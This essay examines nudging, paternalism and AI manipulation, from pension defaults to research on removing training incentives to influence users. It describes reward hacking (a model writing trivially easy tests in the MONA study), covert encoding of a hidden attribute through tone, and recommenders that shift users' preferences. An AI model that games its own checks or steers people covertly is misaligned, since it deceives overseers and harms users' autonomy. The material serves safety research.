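| | Had to sign up | Automatic enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Participants who contributed exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |
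| Average contribution among participants | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Average contribution among all employees | about 2.7% of pay | about 3.8% of pay |

The change also narrowed differences between groups. The share of employees who had joined rose from 43% to 88% among white employees and from 22% to 81% among Black employees.

But the default also led some people to save less. Madrian and Shea estimated how many employees would contribute 3% if automatic enrolment had affected only people who would otherwise have saved nothing. The actual figure was about 12 percentage points higher, so roughly one new employee in eight would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different rate, usually a higher one. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the default as company advice. In the published version of their study, quoted in Econlib (2011), they warn that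 default behaviour may even lower total savings in the plan after a few years.

Later evidence suggests that the long-run gain is positive but small. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees hired just after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired just before. Some of the firms enrolled people automatically, some raised contributions automatically each year, and some did both. A calculation based on the methods of early studies put the average gain at 2.6% of income. When the researchers tracked outcomes over several years, the estimate fell to 0.6%. The average gain was also 0.6% at the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment.

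Part of the reason is that people who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. Many employees also left before they could keep all of their employer's contributions. When people left a job, they withdrew 42% of their savings as cash. Where firms raised contributions by default, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. The calculation for the walking app depended on its gain lasting for the whole period. These results show why a designer should check that assumption, since some people who are left alone take up walking a few months later anyway.

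A score based only on pension contributions would miss what people give up in order to save. Understanding Society (2025) reports that automatic enrolment in the UK has started many people on long-term saving, but warns that it may also have increased their insecure debt and left them without money for an unexpected bill.

### What if people have no settled preference?

Sunstein and Thaler's third premise holds only if people have a judgement of their own that the planner can consult. The economist Robert Sugden and co-authors object that it assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose true preferences would appear if we removed the psychological errors. They doubt that such an agent exists. Someone who takes cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit comes first may not be making a mistake in either case.

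Sunstein and Thaler had already partly conceded this. They wrote that if the order of the food strongly affects what customers choose, then customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They used this point to argue that respecting existing preferences isn't a real alternative to paternalism, but it also makes it harder to say that a nudge leaves people better off as judged by themselves.

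Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replied that the standard works well in many cases. Satellite navigation helps drivers reach places they already want to go, and some nudges help people with a self-control problem they recognise. The standard gives no single answer if people would be content with either of two arrangements, or if the nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it. In those cases, Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people pick when they must choose actively, or asking directly which arrangement is better for their welfare.

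The pension study shows how this might work. Among employees who had to sign up, the most common contribution was 6%. The employer added 50 cents to each dollar contributed up to that rate, but 6% was also the most common choice among recent recruits, most of whom didn't yet qualify for the extra money. So the choices of those who signed up provide some support for a default of 6% and very little for 3%. However, only a minority of new employees signed up. The others hadn't carefully chosen 0%, but they hadn't chosen 6% either, and some may have needed the cash.

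### Can we trust the planner?

Planners can be wrong about what is good for people and can have interests of their own. Sunstein and Thaler accept both points but say the freedom to opt out reduces the danger.

Being free to opt out does protect people, but it protects them least when the nudge is strong. A default works because people tend to stay with it, so few of them leave a bad one. In Madrian and Shea's study, 76% of participants stayed at a default retirement contribution rate that hardly anyone had chosen when employees had to decide for themselves.

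The employer also had a financial interest in the 3% default. After a year's service, an employee who contributed 6% of pay received another 3% from the company, while one who stayed at 3% received only 1.5%. Each employee who stayed at the default saved the company up to 1.5% of their pay. A 3% default was common at the time, so saving money may not have been the motive, but employees could not have told from the rate alone whether the company had chosen it for their benefit or its own.

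An AI system that adapts to each user adds to the problem. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the same food line, so customers can compare notes and complain. If an assistant gives each user a different default, users can't see what others were given. If the assistant scores higher when people keep its suggestions, training may also favour defaults that people don't think to question.

### When the nudge creates its own approval

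Approval is poor evidence if the influence produced it, as with converted Bob or someone with adaptive preferences.

One remedy is to ask people at two different times. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of any change. Suppose a system may change someone only if they approve both before and after. Natural Bob would refuse at the start and Derek the poet would object afterwards, so a system that could predict this would leave both men alone. None of the four judges considered earlier would leave both alone.

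The rule can block helpful nudges. When Diana is tired, she refuses the nudge to exercise and stays on the sofa. The trainer could avoid this by asking her permission in advance, on a day when she already feels energetic for reasons of her own. It couldn't do the same with Bob, because he approves only after the system has converted him. The rule also needs a good forecast of what people will think later, and a company that earns money from their time may not want to ask.

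### Rival definitions of manipulation

Influence can be wrong even if it leaves every option open. Critics of nudging often call it manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

An influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describes manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't consent to or resist an influence they don't know about. But some manipulation is open. When a companion app tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, many notice and get angry, and some stay anyway.

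Under another definition, influence is manipulative if it bypasses or subverts reason. This covers both the guilty goodbye and subliminal messages, but it is harder to apply to cases in the middle. A photograph of a diseased lung may put smokers off without giving them new information, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Dworkin asks whether telling a patient that 90% survive, rather than that 10% die, bypasses their reason or merely informs them. A doctor has to choose one of these framings or give both figures.

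Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition. They set out four criteria that a definition might use:

| Criterion | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | A system may not act on an incentive, or may manipulate by copying human writing |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had reasoned or planned how its influence serves an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
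| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Even developers may not fully understand what a system does |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

They think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. A definition that dropped the requirement of harm and counted all intentional influence would cover far too much. For example, it would include a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, even though the program is supposed to change what pupils believe and a pupil can ask it to.

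Newer work on AI manipulation often focuses on hidden goals. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. This definition fits a shopping assistant that secretly works for an advertiser, but it fits a benevolent system less well, because the system's objective may be public while its methods stay hidden.

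People's sense of what is manipulative isn't reliable. Dworkin describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left supported nudges when the examples were liberal and opposed the same kinds of nudge when the examples were conservative. People on the right did the reverse.

### Persuasion, incentives and coercion

Carroll and colleagues separate manipulation from its neighbours by asking what the person knows and accepts. People who know that someone is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it are responding to persuasion. If they know but don't agree, it is coercion, which leaves them with only one acceptable option. An incentive openly changes what an option is worth, but leaves the others acceptable. Here is how the walking app might use each of them:

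| Method | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains what a daily walk does for the heart |
| Incentive | Pays the user a pound for each walk |
| Nudge | Puts a walk in the calendar, which the user can delete |
| Coercion | Locks the user's phone until they have walked |
| Manipulation | Pretends that a friend is waiting in the park |

The boundaries are not sharp. A pound means little to most users, but someone without money for food could find it hard to refuse. Manipulation can also be truthful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes.

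### Three cases

These definitions differ in how they classify the fair trustee from the investment game, the planner that briefly excluded players, and a doctor who withholds a prognosis to spare a patient's feelings.

| | Fair trustee | Excluding planner | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the doctor's aim includes the patient's feelings |
| Intent | Probably | Probably | Yes |
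| Covertness | Repayments visible, purpose hidden | Exclusion visible, strategy hidden at first | The patient doesn't know |
| Harm | Rare, but possible for cautious investors | Possible for an excluded player | Depends on what the patient would have decided |
| Paternalism | No | No | Yes, unless the patient agreed |

The trustee and the planner aren't paternalistic under Dworkin's definition because neither had the good of the person it influenced as its objective. The trustee's objective was equality, and the planner's was a group total. One could even defend the planner by appealing to Mill, since a player who keeps everything leaves less for the others, but that defense would not cover cutting off players who had just given back a good share.

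Dworkin's discussion of transparency suggests a further test. A nudge limits people's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they learned about it, and the nudge would then stop working. An investor who learned that the trustee meant to equalise the totals might well keep sending money, since both sides usually did well. Someone who would have earned more by investing very little would probably stop. Nearly everyone would stop if they learned that the MAX trustee planned to keep whatever it could at the end. So the fair trustee manipulated few people, if any, while MAX's early generosity is a much clearer case of manipulation.

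The excluding planner also does fairly well. The simple rule based on its strategy worked about as well when players knew how the rule operated, so the influence didn't depend on secrecy. Agreeing to accept offers from a manager with an undisclosed strategy is normal in a short paid game. The same consent would mean much less if a welfare office used the strategy where people's rent was at stake.

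The doctor does worst, because a patient who learned that the doctor hides bad news would stop finding the doctor's silence reassuring. Yet this may not be manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, which concerns decisions. As Dworkin notes, a doctor who hides a fatal illness may be trying to affect the patient's mood and not any particular choice. Hiding the illness is still paternalism, and it becomes more serious if the patient has decisions to make, such as whether to spend a last summer in hospital. The doctor can avoid most of the problem by asking patients early how much they want to know. Someone who says they would rather not hear the odds has consented to silence about them, but not to being given false ones.

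Openness doesn't always make influence less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which some people knew that a default had been chosen because defaults are usually effective, and it worked just as well on them. A developer who says a nudge has to be secret should have evidence for that, and such evidence would itself be a reason to suspect the nudge.

### Flourishing and consent

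These arguments now matter in practice to AI developers. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn that such systems could become paternalistic by relying on hidden assumptions about values, pushing users towards a narrow set of them, and calling this benevolent.

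They propose letting users and communities choose the goals. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help them live up to their own higher aims, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those aims. A person who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

This handles the choice of goals well but leaves many everyday decisions unsettled. The same paper suggests that an assistant's memory could give a user's long-term projects priority over impulsive requests, but someone has to decide which requests are impulsive. If Alice orders fast food after a bad day, the assistant may be right to remind her of her plan. If she orders it because she has changed her mind about dieting, the same reminder gets in her way. An assistant that uses her old instructions as evidence of her true values will struggle to tell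 these cases apart. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an assistant may resist what a user says they want.

They also propose judging an assistant partly by whether it helps users build the skills to do a task without it. This would help to limit influence over participation, because a user who no longer needs the assistant would count as a success.

### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers also influence people who know less than they do, and the law already regulates this. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes holding conversational AI to a standard similar to that of a fiduciary, who must act loyally in another person's interest. An assistant would have to put the user's interests ahead of engagement, protect private information and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would have to say so when a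 user asked about small-business loans.

Erickson argues that even if software can't owe anyone loyalty, the companies that build and run these assistants can, and that they have designed the assistants to seem like trusted advisers. That seems right, since there has to be someone who can be held legally responsible.

The harder objection is that a strict fiduciary might fail to respect people's autonomy, for example by refusing to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks the assistant should give the information with a warning, and refuse only in extreme cases, such as requests for help with self-harm. For cases in between, Erickson considers how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or builds up slowly, and, like Mill, whether it falls on other people.

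Fiduciary duties would help most where a company profits at the user's expense. The core of the duty of loyalty is a ban on self-dealing, or using a position of trust for one's own advantage without consent. An AI companion that makes people feel guilty for leaving, because its owner earns money from their time, breaks that duty. But a system with a benevolent objective can have a strong incentive to influence people without gaining anything at their expense, just as a loyal doctor might still hide a prognosis. To cover such cases, a developer would have to add the duties to inform people and get their consent, which are also part of professional ethics.

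### The European ban

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI. While the AI Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) pointed out that its ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques needed clearer terms. The paper proposed identifying these techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, but warned against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. More covert influence is more often manipulative, but a test based only on covertness will sometimes be wrong.

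Article 5 of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

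A distorting effect on behaviour is enough, so a regulator needn't prove that anyone intended it. This matters for systems that learn manipulative strategies nobody planned. But the requirement of significant harm excludes much of what Mill and Dworkin would object to.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban confirm this with the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. Users may feel temporary discomfort and stress, but the benefits to their health outweigh this, so the Commission does not consider significant harm likely. In his entry, Dworkin finds even subliminal messages that encourage cinema-goers to buy fruit instead of popcorn morally dubious, because people have no chance to resist them. Unless the smokers had agreed to the technique, the chatbot would be paternalistic and, by most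 definitions, manipulative. A developer could therefore comply with this part of the Act and still train a system to manipulate people for their own good.

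## Ways to remove the reward for influence

A legal ban doesn't change the objective, so a system that obeys it can still score higher by influencing people in ways the ban allows. Several researchers have instead tried to remove the reward for influence by changing the objective or the training. Most of their proposals make one of the original argument's four premises false: that the score depends on how people fare over time; that how they fare depends on what they do, believe or want; that the system can affect those things; and that training selects whatever scores highest.

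### Shorter horizons

The simplest proposal is to drop "over time" from the first premise and score each action only on the next step. A system then gains nothing from changes in people that would raise its score later, so the walking app, for example, would stop nagging.

Carroll and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 explains why long horizons favour influence, found that shortening the horizon has three effects, two of which help. First, a system with a shorter horizon can't learn in training the kinds of influence that take many steps. Second, other kinds remain possible but are no longer worthwhile. Bob's conversion, for example, is worthwhile only from the third step onwards.

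The third effect is harmful, because a short horizon also hides the long-term costs of influence. Their example is clickbait, which gets a good response at first but makes readers lose faith in the recommendations. Here it is with invented scores, assuming that a disillusioned reader stays disillusioned:

| | Clickbait | Ordinary article |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 8 | 5 |
| Disillusioned reader | 3 | 1 |

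A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait every time. Over ten steps it earns 8 + (9 × 3) = 35, whereas ordinary articles would have earned 50. A system that looks two steps ahead compares showing clickbait twice (8 + 3 = 11) with showing an ordinary article and then clickbait (5 + 8 = 13), so it shows the ordinary article first. If it replans after every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

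No choice of planning horizon eliminates every incentive to influence people. A very short horizon also removes most of a system's usefulness for long-term tasks, such as planning a course of lessons.

### Keeping a system short-sighted

Setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argued earlier for short horizons and also showed how they can fail. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if it wouldn't. For example, a news recommender could predict more accurately by making its readers more predictable, and short-sighted training is meant to hide that incentive.

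In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5, but a short-sighted agent should defect because it considers only the current round. Cooperation represents any action that gives up reward now to change the future, such as converting Bob.

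Simple short-sighted learners almost always defected, as intended. Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this added, many learners cooperated, although each one's own reward had not changed. Learners that happened to invest in their future were doing better at the time of selection, so the procedure copied them.

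Companies may do something similar without noticing. If a company trains ten short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the most users after a month, it is selecting over a one-month horizon.

Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited the next one to arrive. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulation of news recommendation.

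### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

A short-sighted system can still act with the future in mind if an overseer judges which actions will be useful later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a language model. Under its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, each action earns its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of its later usefulness. Training ignores what actually happens afterwards, so the system can learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer.

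In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers graded using those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and code that did little more than pass them. Its score rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the same rewards, the model trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better code.

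Writing easy tests is like persuading a runner that 6 km is plenty, since in both cases an early step lowers the standard for a later one. The experiment is good evidence that a short horizon can stop a language model from learning such a strategy, but weaker evidence about influence on people, because the model lowered only the standards in its own tests.

MONA doesn't help with problems that take a single step, such as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, so a chatbot could score well by impressing the overseer.

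One response is to let raters see how advice turned out before they judge it, as in the follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues proposed for wellbeing. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this restores the longer-term incentive. In another of their experiments, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loans, using data in which nationality predicted the right decision. In one version, approval for the rewriting depended on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model learned to signal nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully.

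MONA also rules out good strategies that an overseer wouldn't understand. The researchers cite move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant. They presented MONA as preparation for far more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025.

### Leaving preferences out of the score

The method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon. The system can still change people's preferences, which is the third premise, but training scores it as if it couldn't.

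The method is for "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are both subtle and manipulable. Something is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a technology company to write down which views its users should hold.

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram and mark the delicate variables, such as a user's preferences.
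2. Choose a default way for the system to behave, and predict how the delicate variables would develop under it.
3. Work out the consequences of each possible action as usual, but use the predicted values wherever a result depends on a delicate variable.
4. Train the system on the resulting score.

In symbols, with a for the action and d for the default:

```
ordinary score         U(a, Z_a)     Z_a = preferences if the system does a
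path-specific score    U(a, Z_d)     Z_d = preferences if the system does d
```

Suppose a news app shows a user 100 stories a week for two weeks, either all about politics or all about gardening. The user clicks on 40% of politics stories and 50% of gardening stories. A week of politics raises the first figure to 80%, while gardening changes nothing. Taking gardening as the default, the clicks are:

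| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Ordinary score | Week 2 with default preferences | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 40 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Gardening | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The ordinary score is higher when the system makes the user keener on politics. The path-specific score doesn't count the extra 40 clicks, so gardening scores higher. In the diagram, no path now leads from the system's action through the user's preferences to the score, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those preferences.

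In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent fetches an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path beside a river earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the score as if the person were still on the path, pushing them gains the agent nothing, so it goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no incentive to help them out.

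### Influence by accident

Removing the incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if its remaining behavior is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate variable be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people face influences from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, although one bad case is enough to disprove it.

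In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, where users grow more interested in whatever they see, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. The method reduced accuracy only a little and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps returning to the same topics. The mobile game that kept promoting its expensive mace had the same weakness.

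The simulation treated users' loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately influence, because a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service. The methods therefore did not appreciably affect how loyalty changed. A developer worried about systems that hold on to people would have to mark participation as delicate too, but then the system would not be rewarded for keeping users by being useful.

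The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effects it requires, because nobody can observe a world in which the system acted but the user's preferences developed as if it hadn't. Developers therefore also need a model of how preferences change.

### Charging for changed preferences

Another approach keeps all four premises but penalizes influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender on three equally weighted scores, each measuring the value of the items users chose. The first judged value by users' preferences at the time, the second by their initial preferences, and the third by the preferences they would have developed "naturally". The more the recommender changed users' preferences, the worse it was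 likely to do on the last two scores.

These are the results for simulated users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, first score only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, first score only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

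With the first score alone, the longer horizon increased engagement but led the system to choose items that users would have disliked by their earlier standards. With all three scores, the longer horizon did better, because the system could now account for how changing people would lower its later scores. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

The high sum in the last row is expected because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise it. More usefully, the method still worked when the recommender learned from a predictive model of the users, trained only on what they saw and chose. Measured by the simulated users' true preferences, recommenders trained this way achieved 15.52 using all three scores and 3.36 using only the first. But the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real preferences are probably more complicated.

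Penalizing a system whenever users depart from their initial preferences also gives it a reason to keep good arguments away from them. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and that the first is often better because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. The 2022 paper acknowledges this problem with penalties and also uses natural preferences partly for that reason.

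In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered two related objectives, one of which scores each step only by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This is close to a path-specific objective, and it can still reward influence. If Derek would naturally go on dreaming of being a poet, the system scores well by making him a poet, and his later misery doesn't lower its score.

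The other objective rules out any policy that changes how preferences would naturally develop, and selects the best of the rest. This limits the fourth premise, because training no longer selects the highest-scoring policy overall. It would leave Derek alone, but it is so strict that doing nothing was the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples.

### What would have happened anyway

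Penalties, bans and most path-specific scores require an account of what people would have been like without the system, which is hard to give. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues began with an ideal user who could see and process all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used a recommender that picks items at random. Random recommendations don't steer people, but they can still change them, as the news simulation showed.

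For a chatbot, the obvious equivalent of doing nothing is silence, which is itself a strong message to someone who has just said they feel hopeless. It also matters when the silence begins. Someone who has asked an assistant for advice every day for three years would be a different person if the assistant had never existed, and different again if it stopped replying tomorrow. A system that compares itself with its own sudden absence could get credit for meeting a need it created.

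People's preferences may also change for the worse without the system's influence. If someone's friends are gradually drawing them into a conspiracy theory, a penalty for departing from the preferences they would have developed without the system penalizes it for giving them accurate information that changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues still think the comparison with inaction is useful in theory. They add that if inaction is especially hard to define for a product, that is a reason for more caution about its influence.

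### Giving every version of the person a veto

Some influence is welcome to everyone it affects, including the person before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

```
EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)     for every reachable θ
```

EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of the person in cognitive state θ. The system then chooses a policy from this set such that no other policy in the set is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. Like the ban on changing preferences, this limits the fourth premise, but it allows beneficial influence.

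Inaction always passes, and it is the only policy that passes for Bob, because natural Bob vetoes any policy that might show him a conspiracy theory. When Diana is tired, she also vetoes the nudge to exercise, no matter how glad she would be afterwards.

The more versions there are, the more likely a veto becomes. If each version independently had a 95% chance of accepting a policy, ten versions would all accept it 60% of the time, and fifty versions only 8% of the time. Real versions of one person would agree more often, but a single strong objection would still be enough to veto the policy.

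The rule is stricter still because "reachable" includes every state that some policy could produce, however foolish or malicious the policy. Suppose a maths tutor could teach so badly that a pupil came to hate the subject and would rather have no lessons at all. Under the rule, that hypothetical pupil's preference would block good lessons for the real one. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the less the rule lets it do. A developer could exclude the versions of the pupil that only a bad tutor would produce, but would then be deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

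Therapists have a similar problem, because a depressed person may feel sure that treatment is pointless, and changing that belief may be part of the treatment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be the whole value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They suggest that if inaction is the only acceptable policy, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is a fair question about Bob's conspiracy feed, but one pupil's reluctance would be a poor reason for nobody to build a maths tutor.

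The other remedies are no better suited to tutors and therapists. If beliefs count as delicate, a path-specific score gives a tutor no credit for what pupils learn, and a penalty for changed preferences lowers a therapist's score for lasting success. Keeping a person's initial preferences fixed can be worse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, so a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences encourages them, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

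The most practical option is probably to remove the reward for only some kinds of influence. An AI maths tutor could get full credit for what pupils learn about fractions, but none for changing their politics or making them fonder of the tutor. This suits a product with one narrow purpose, but is much harder to do for a general assistant, which might discuss fractions, politics and marriage with the same user.

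### Rewarding options instead of welfare

All these remedies still score the system by some measure of what people want or how they fare. Another option drops that part of the first premise and rewards the system for how much people are able to do. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", proposed this for robots and tested it with real users. A robot helping someone down a blocked hallway can clear the way without knowing where they are going, and leave that decision to them.

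Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Recent studies use a version defined as the mutual information between the person's actions and the later state of the world, which is how much you learn about one by observing the other. Suppose someone chooses at random among four doors that lead to different rooms. Knowing their choice tells you which room they will be in, so their empowerment is two bits. If the robot locks two of the doors, their empowerment falls to one bit. Locking a third reduces it to zero.

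A system scored this way doesn't need a model of what is good for people, and it gains nothing from making them easier to please. It could still raise its score by making their habits less predictable. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about what a person will do, so someone who happily uses the same door every day has an empowerment of zero, even with all four doors open. The original definition avoids this problem by using the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices could give, but that is harder to compute.

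People sometimes want fewer options, too. A score based only on options would count Alice's ban on fast food as a loss.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block containing a wrong guess, which the programmer then has to fix. The paper argues that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write it for them and stop at the next real decision.

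To decide where the assistant should stop writing, the researchers cut existing programs at random places and had a language model estimate the probability of each next piece of text. They kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. For example, if the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.90 after three and 0.27 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant is trained to write the first three pieces.

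Eighteen people then tried this assistant and an untrained one that was limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, while the untrained one made 333, of which they accepted 6.2%. People also deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained assistant.

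The training used no ratings from users, so it didn't reward the assistant for flattering anyone, an advantage over training on thumbs-up ratings. However, all the tasks were competitive programming problems, and an assistant that finishes lines of code has little chance to change what a programmer wants. The study shows that people can like an assistant trained to leave decisions to them, but it doesn't test whether this kind of objective would still work in a system that talks to people about their lives.

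### Whose options?

Giving one person more options can take them away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one user on a small grid of squares while a bystander tried to reach goals of their own. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. The researchers trained it either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with that. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander did:

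| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant trained on empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user.

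The options-based objective did less damage than goal inference, especially when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user. The options-based assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's options, so it had less reason to stop the bystander.

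The researchers also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum weighted both people equally, but other weights were possible, and the researchers see no objective way to decide whom to favour. The assistant would also have to know what actions are open to each bystander, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.
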